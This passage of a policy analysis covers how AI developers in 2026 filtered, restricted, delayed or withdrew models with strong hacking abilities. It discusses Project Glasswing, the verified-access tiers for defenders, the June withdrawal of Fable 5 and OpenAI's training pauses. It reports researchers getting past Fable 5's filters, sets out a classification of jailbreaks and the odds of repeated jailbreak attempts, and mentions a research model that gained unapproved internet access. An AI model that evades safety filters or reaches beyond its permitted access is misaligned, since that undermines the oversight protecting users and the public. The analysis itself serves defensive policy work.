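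The change also made some people trust Anthropic less. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle and accuses the company of breaking promises that people had relied on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. That is a fair reply to the charge of deception, but it also shows how little a voluntary threshold binds a company. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are good enough. Unless they do, a safety case leaves a company even more room for judgement than a threshold does.

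The remaining option is to apply the same safeguards to every frontier model, whatever its test results. Microsoft wants governments to test every model that defines the frontier before it is released, because such models may have new abilities and poorly understood risks. Anthropic has already done something similar for biological weapons. It added safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, and found the drawbacks reasonable.

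This avoids most arguments about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but someone still has to define the frontier, and a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking could fall outside it. The strongest protections are also too demanding to apply to every model. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Developers can put basic safeguards on every frontier model, but they still need some kind of threshold to decide when a model requires more.

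## Restricting, delaying or withdrawing a model

A developer that considers a model too dangerous for an ordinary release has several options. The table lists them from mildest to strongest.

| Response | What it means | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Anyone can use the model, but software blocks dangerous requests | Claude Fable 5 |
| Verified access | People who show that they do security work meet fewer blocks | OpenAI's Daybreak |
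| Selected partners | Only organisations the developer has chosen can use the model | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Delay | Nobody outside gets the model until its safeguards are ready | OpenAI's Astra |
| Pause | The developer stops some of its own training or research | OpenAI, in August and September |
| Withdrawal | People who already had the model lose it | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

Developers often combine these measures. OpenAI delayed Astra, then released it with filters and at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work.

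### Filters on dangerous requests

A filter is a smaller AI system that checks a conversation and steps in when a request or an answer looks harmful. When the filters on Fable 5 block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has a second filter that monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through while another model checks it.

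People try to get past filters with jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of phrasing a request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one gets an answer that the filter blocked only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a single dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to stop every jailbreak. It therefore blocks many requests that are almost certainly harmless, so that a minor jailbreak gains an attacker little.

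In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. Refusals alone won't stop a patient attacker, but OpenAI has other filters and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky, which should make success harder in practice.

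Stricter filters also block more defenders, as Madhavapeddy found when Claude Fable refused to examine a library. Both companies therefore let some users bypass the filters.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too dangerous and had no filters strong enough to make release safe enough. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, including some that might be less careful, so it gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair important software first. It never planned to release Mythos Preview itself to everyone. It intended to test new filters on a less dangerous Claude Opus model, then release later models of Mythos's ability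 once the filters were good enough.

Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

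Anthropic's own early finds included a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

In a May update under the same title, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

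Mozilla's number is the most convincing because it is a count of repairs. The total of 10,000 is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't say who rated the flaws, and outside reviewers had confirmed only 62.4% of the model's high and critical ratings for open-source software.

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

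### Why Anthropic relaxed the secrecy rule

At first, partners could not share their findings outside the programme. Anthropic told Quartz that the partners had asked for this. They worried about exposing sensitive findings and about attackers targeting them if their membership became known.

Critics replied that the rule put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. His letter probably didn't cause Anthropic to loosen its terms, because the company had started telling partners about the change the week before, but others had been making the same complaint.

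Under the new terms, partners can say they belong to Glasswing. They can also share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, maintainers, journalists and the public if they follow the usual disclosure rules. Banks with access were already passing findings to smaller banks without it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* points out that a few dozen organisations would still see everything first.

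The old rule was a mistake even if the partners wanted it. Large and small companies run much of the same software, so a flaw that one partner finds may affect thousands of organisations outside the programme. Ordinary coordinated disclosure already keeps dangerous details private until there is a patch.

### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that anyone who passes an identity check and meets objective criteria should be able to join, and that choosing a list of deserving organisations isn't "practical or appropriate". The company wants to automate more of the process.

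OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels differ in practice. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. For a verified defender, it wrote one and tried it on a test server. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, would use the exploit on a live system.

In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. On 6 October, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier. The table draws on OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

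| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as checking flaws and analysing malware | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Writing exploits and authorised attacks on test targets | Daybreak Red | Red Team Access, for up to 75 people in an organisation |
| Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | No separate tier | Specialized Access, for up to 25 people |
| Individuals | Can apply for both tiers | Defense Access only |
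| Evidence | Identity check, secure account, legal statement about the work | The same kind of checks, plus proof of past security work for the higher tiers |
| Who decides | OpenAI | Anthropic, together with the US government for the highest tier |

The choice of tier greatly affects how often a model complies with requests for advanced attacks, such as getting around a login. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of these requests by default and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters but not the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%.

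OpenAI's scheme is better for an independent researcher who writes exploits, because Anthropic offers access for that work only to organisations. Anthropic is clearer about what applicants must show. For example, a small testing firm needs at least a year in business, two testers with recognised certificates and a sample of recent work. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has made Red Team applicants wait longer.

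Both schemes check people's identities, which is easier than predicting what they will do. An attacker could also steal a verified person's account. The companies therefore require stronger logins and monitor how people use the models.

Another approach gives defenders the model's results without letting them prompt it directly. Since 21 August, business customers of Claude Security have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code and get a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because nobody can steer the model towards an attack. However, a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker, so this approach works only if customers scan just their own code.

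### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took effect immediately. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

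Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. It later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's filters and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

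If those tests are right, the order withheld nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But the company was testing its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. A bypass so soon after launch was also a fair reason to ask what else might get past the safeguards. Demanding quick tests would have been reasonable, but the case for switching off the model worldwide looks weak.

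The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks.

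The government treated OpenAI less severely. According to DW, it asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was in ordinary use with filters. A limited first release is less disruptive than a withdrawal because users don't yet depend on the model. Governments also can't count on withdrawal as a last resort. It worked in June because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

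### Delays and pauses by the companies

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice since the Hugging Face break-in. The first time, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI said it did this because of the break-in and early signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. It used the time to cut off risky work from the internet and to monitor more of its training. It estimates that monitored work needs about 20% more computing power. The second time, it held back its largest training run until 28 August, when its new security requirements were in place.

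The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

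These pauses mainly reduce the danger from a model that acts on its own inside a laboratory. They give outside defenders little help, because defenders can't use a model that doesn't exist yet to find flaws. The reported pause in encryption research is instead meant to keep a dangerous discovery from being made and stolen.

### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction keeps a capability from attackers only until they can get a similar model without filters. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put these models six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity in October 2026 (*Open-weight models*). The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

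On these figures, the head start from Mythos Preview, which began on 7 April, would have ended between early August and early November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up faster, coming out about two weeks after Glasswing began and scoring slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the institute's expert tasks. But OpenAI released it with filters, so attackers had less freedom with it than they would with an open-weight model.

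*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that freely available models had already closed the gap. The measurements suggest that this claim was premature, though the gap is short and seems to be shrinking.

Withholding a model from everyone shortens the head start defenders have before open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models are six months behind and a developer withholds its model for two months, defenders have four months left to use it. A delay is worthwhile if the developer needs the time to make the model safe, but the developer should give trusted defenders access as soon as it can.

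Whether six months is enough depends on the safeguard:

| Safeguard | Time needed to repair or replace it | Is six months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Software with a paid team and automatic updates | About two weeks for a typical serious flaw | Usually |
| Software maintained by volunteers | Depends on how many flaws are waiting | For the worst flaws, if maintainers get them first |
| Equipment that nobody can update | Until the owner replaces it | Rarely, though owners may be able to disconnect it |
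| Approval of bank payments by voice alone | Short, if the bank already has another check | Yes |
| Encryption in general use | 10 to 20 years | Only for a few large operators |

The two-week figure is Anthropic's average from May for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. It probably understates how long maintainers take, since the flaws they had fixed by then were likely the easier ones. Even so, six months is plenty of time to fix almost any single software flaw.

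The main difficulty is the number of flaws. At its recent pace, Anthropic could report only about an eighth of its remaining candidate flaws in six and a half months. A head start could still be long enough for the dangerous flaws if the company finds and reports those first.

A well-staffed project can also lose its head start if attackers turn a published fix into an exploit before users receive it. Mozilla had used Mythos to find hundreds of flaws, but anyone could read a fix once it was in Firefox's public code. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Projects with a head start should therefore shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

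Six and a half months is about 5% of a ten-year encryption migration. Restricting a model might protect some of the largest services while they switch, but it can't protect everyone else for long enough.

### Objections to restricting access

**It favours large firms.** Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies' new power to help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic can reply that makers of operating systems and browsers should get access first because repairing their products protects billions of people. That is a good reason to admit Apple and Microsoft, but a less persuasive one for admitting CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and gained early use of a tool their smaller competitors couldn't have.

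**It leaves small maintainers out.** This was a serious fault of Glasswing at first, because open-source projects depended largely on what Anthropic or the partners chose to send them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since done a good deal to correct the problem, though none of their help pays for volunteers' time. Individual maintainers can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. OpenAI has given more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scans.

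**The criteria are secret.** Anthropic published its general reason for choosing Glasswing partners, but an organisation it left out couldn't tell how close it had come. The October rules are much clearer. The government has been less open. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the June order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and weren't legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). Officials may need to keep an attack method secret, but that doesn't justify hiding the standard they apply.

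**Rivals abroad will ignore any restriction**, so it can only help for the few months before they catch up. It can still be worth imposing for that time, but there is a strong argument against shutting out foreign defenders, because hospitals and banks in other countries run the same software and will face the same attackers. After the June order, American organisations got Mythos 5 back while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

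### What to settle in advance

A developer should be free to filter, delay or restrict its own model at once. Withdrawing a model people already use needs more care, especially when a government orders it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The law could name one agency to decide and require CAISI to test the evidence. In an emergency, the agency could act first, but its order should lapse after perhaps two weeks unless the tests support it.

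The main evidence should be a comparison with what attackers can already use. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale covers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic hasn't said how it will combine these four measures. By its account, the June method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it would score high for ease of use. But if every other model could do the same, the method added nothing to what attackers could already do. A simple average could make a harmless jailbreak look fairly serious, so the other three measures should count only if the jailbreak adds ability beyond existing tools.

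The hardest thing to decide is when to end a restriction. Anthropic promised to release a model like Mythos once it had much stronger filters, but didn't say how strong. On 2 June it wrote that it didn't have such filters yet and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic says testers had spent thousands of hours on the filters before the launch, so the decision may well have been sound, but outsiders had no standard to judge it by.

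A developer could instead announce the test that its filters must pass, such as withstanding a fixed number of hours of expert attacks without a universal jailbreak. It should also set a date, no more than six months away, on which the restriction ends unless the developer publishes reasons to renew it. If an open-weight model matches the restricted one before then, the developer should immediately widen access for defenders, since attackers will already have equivalent capabilities.
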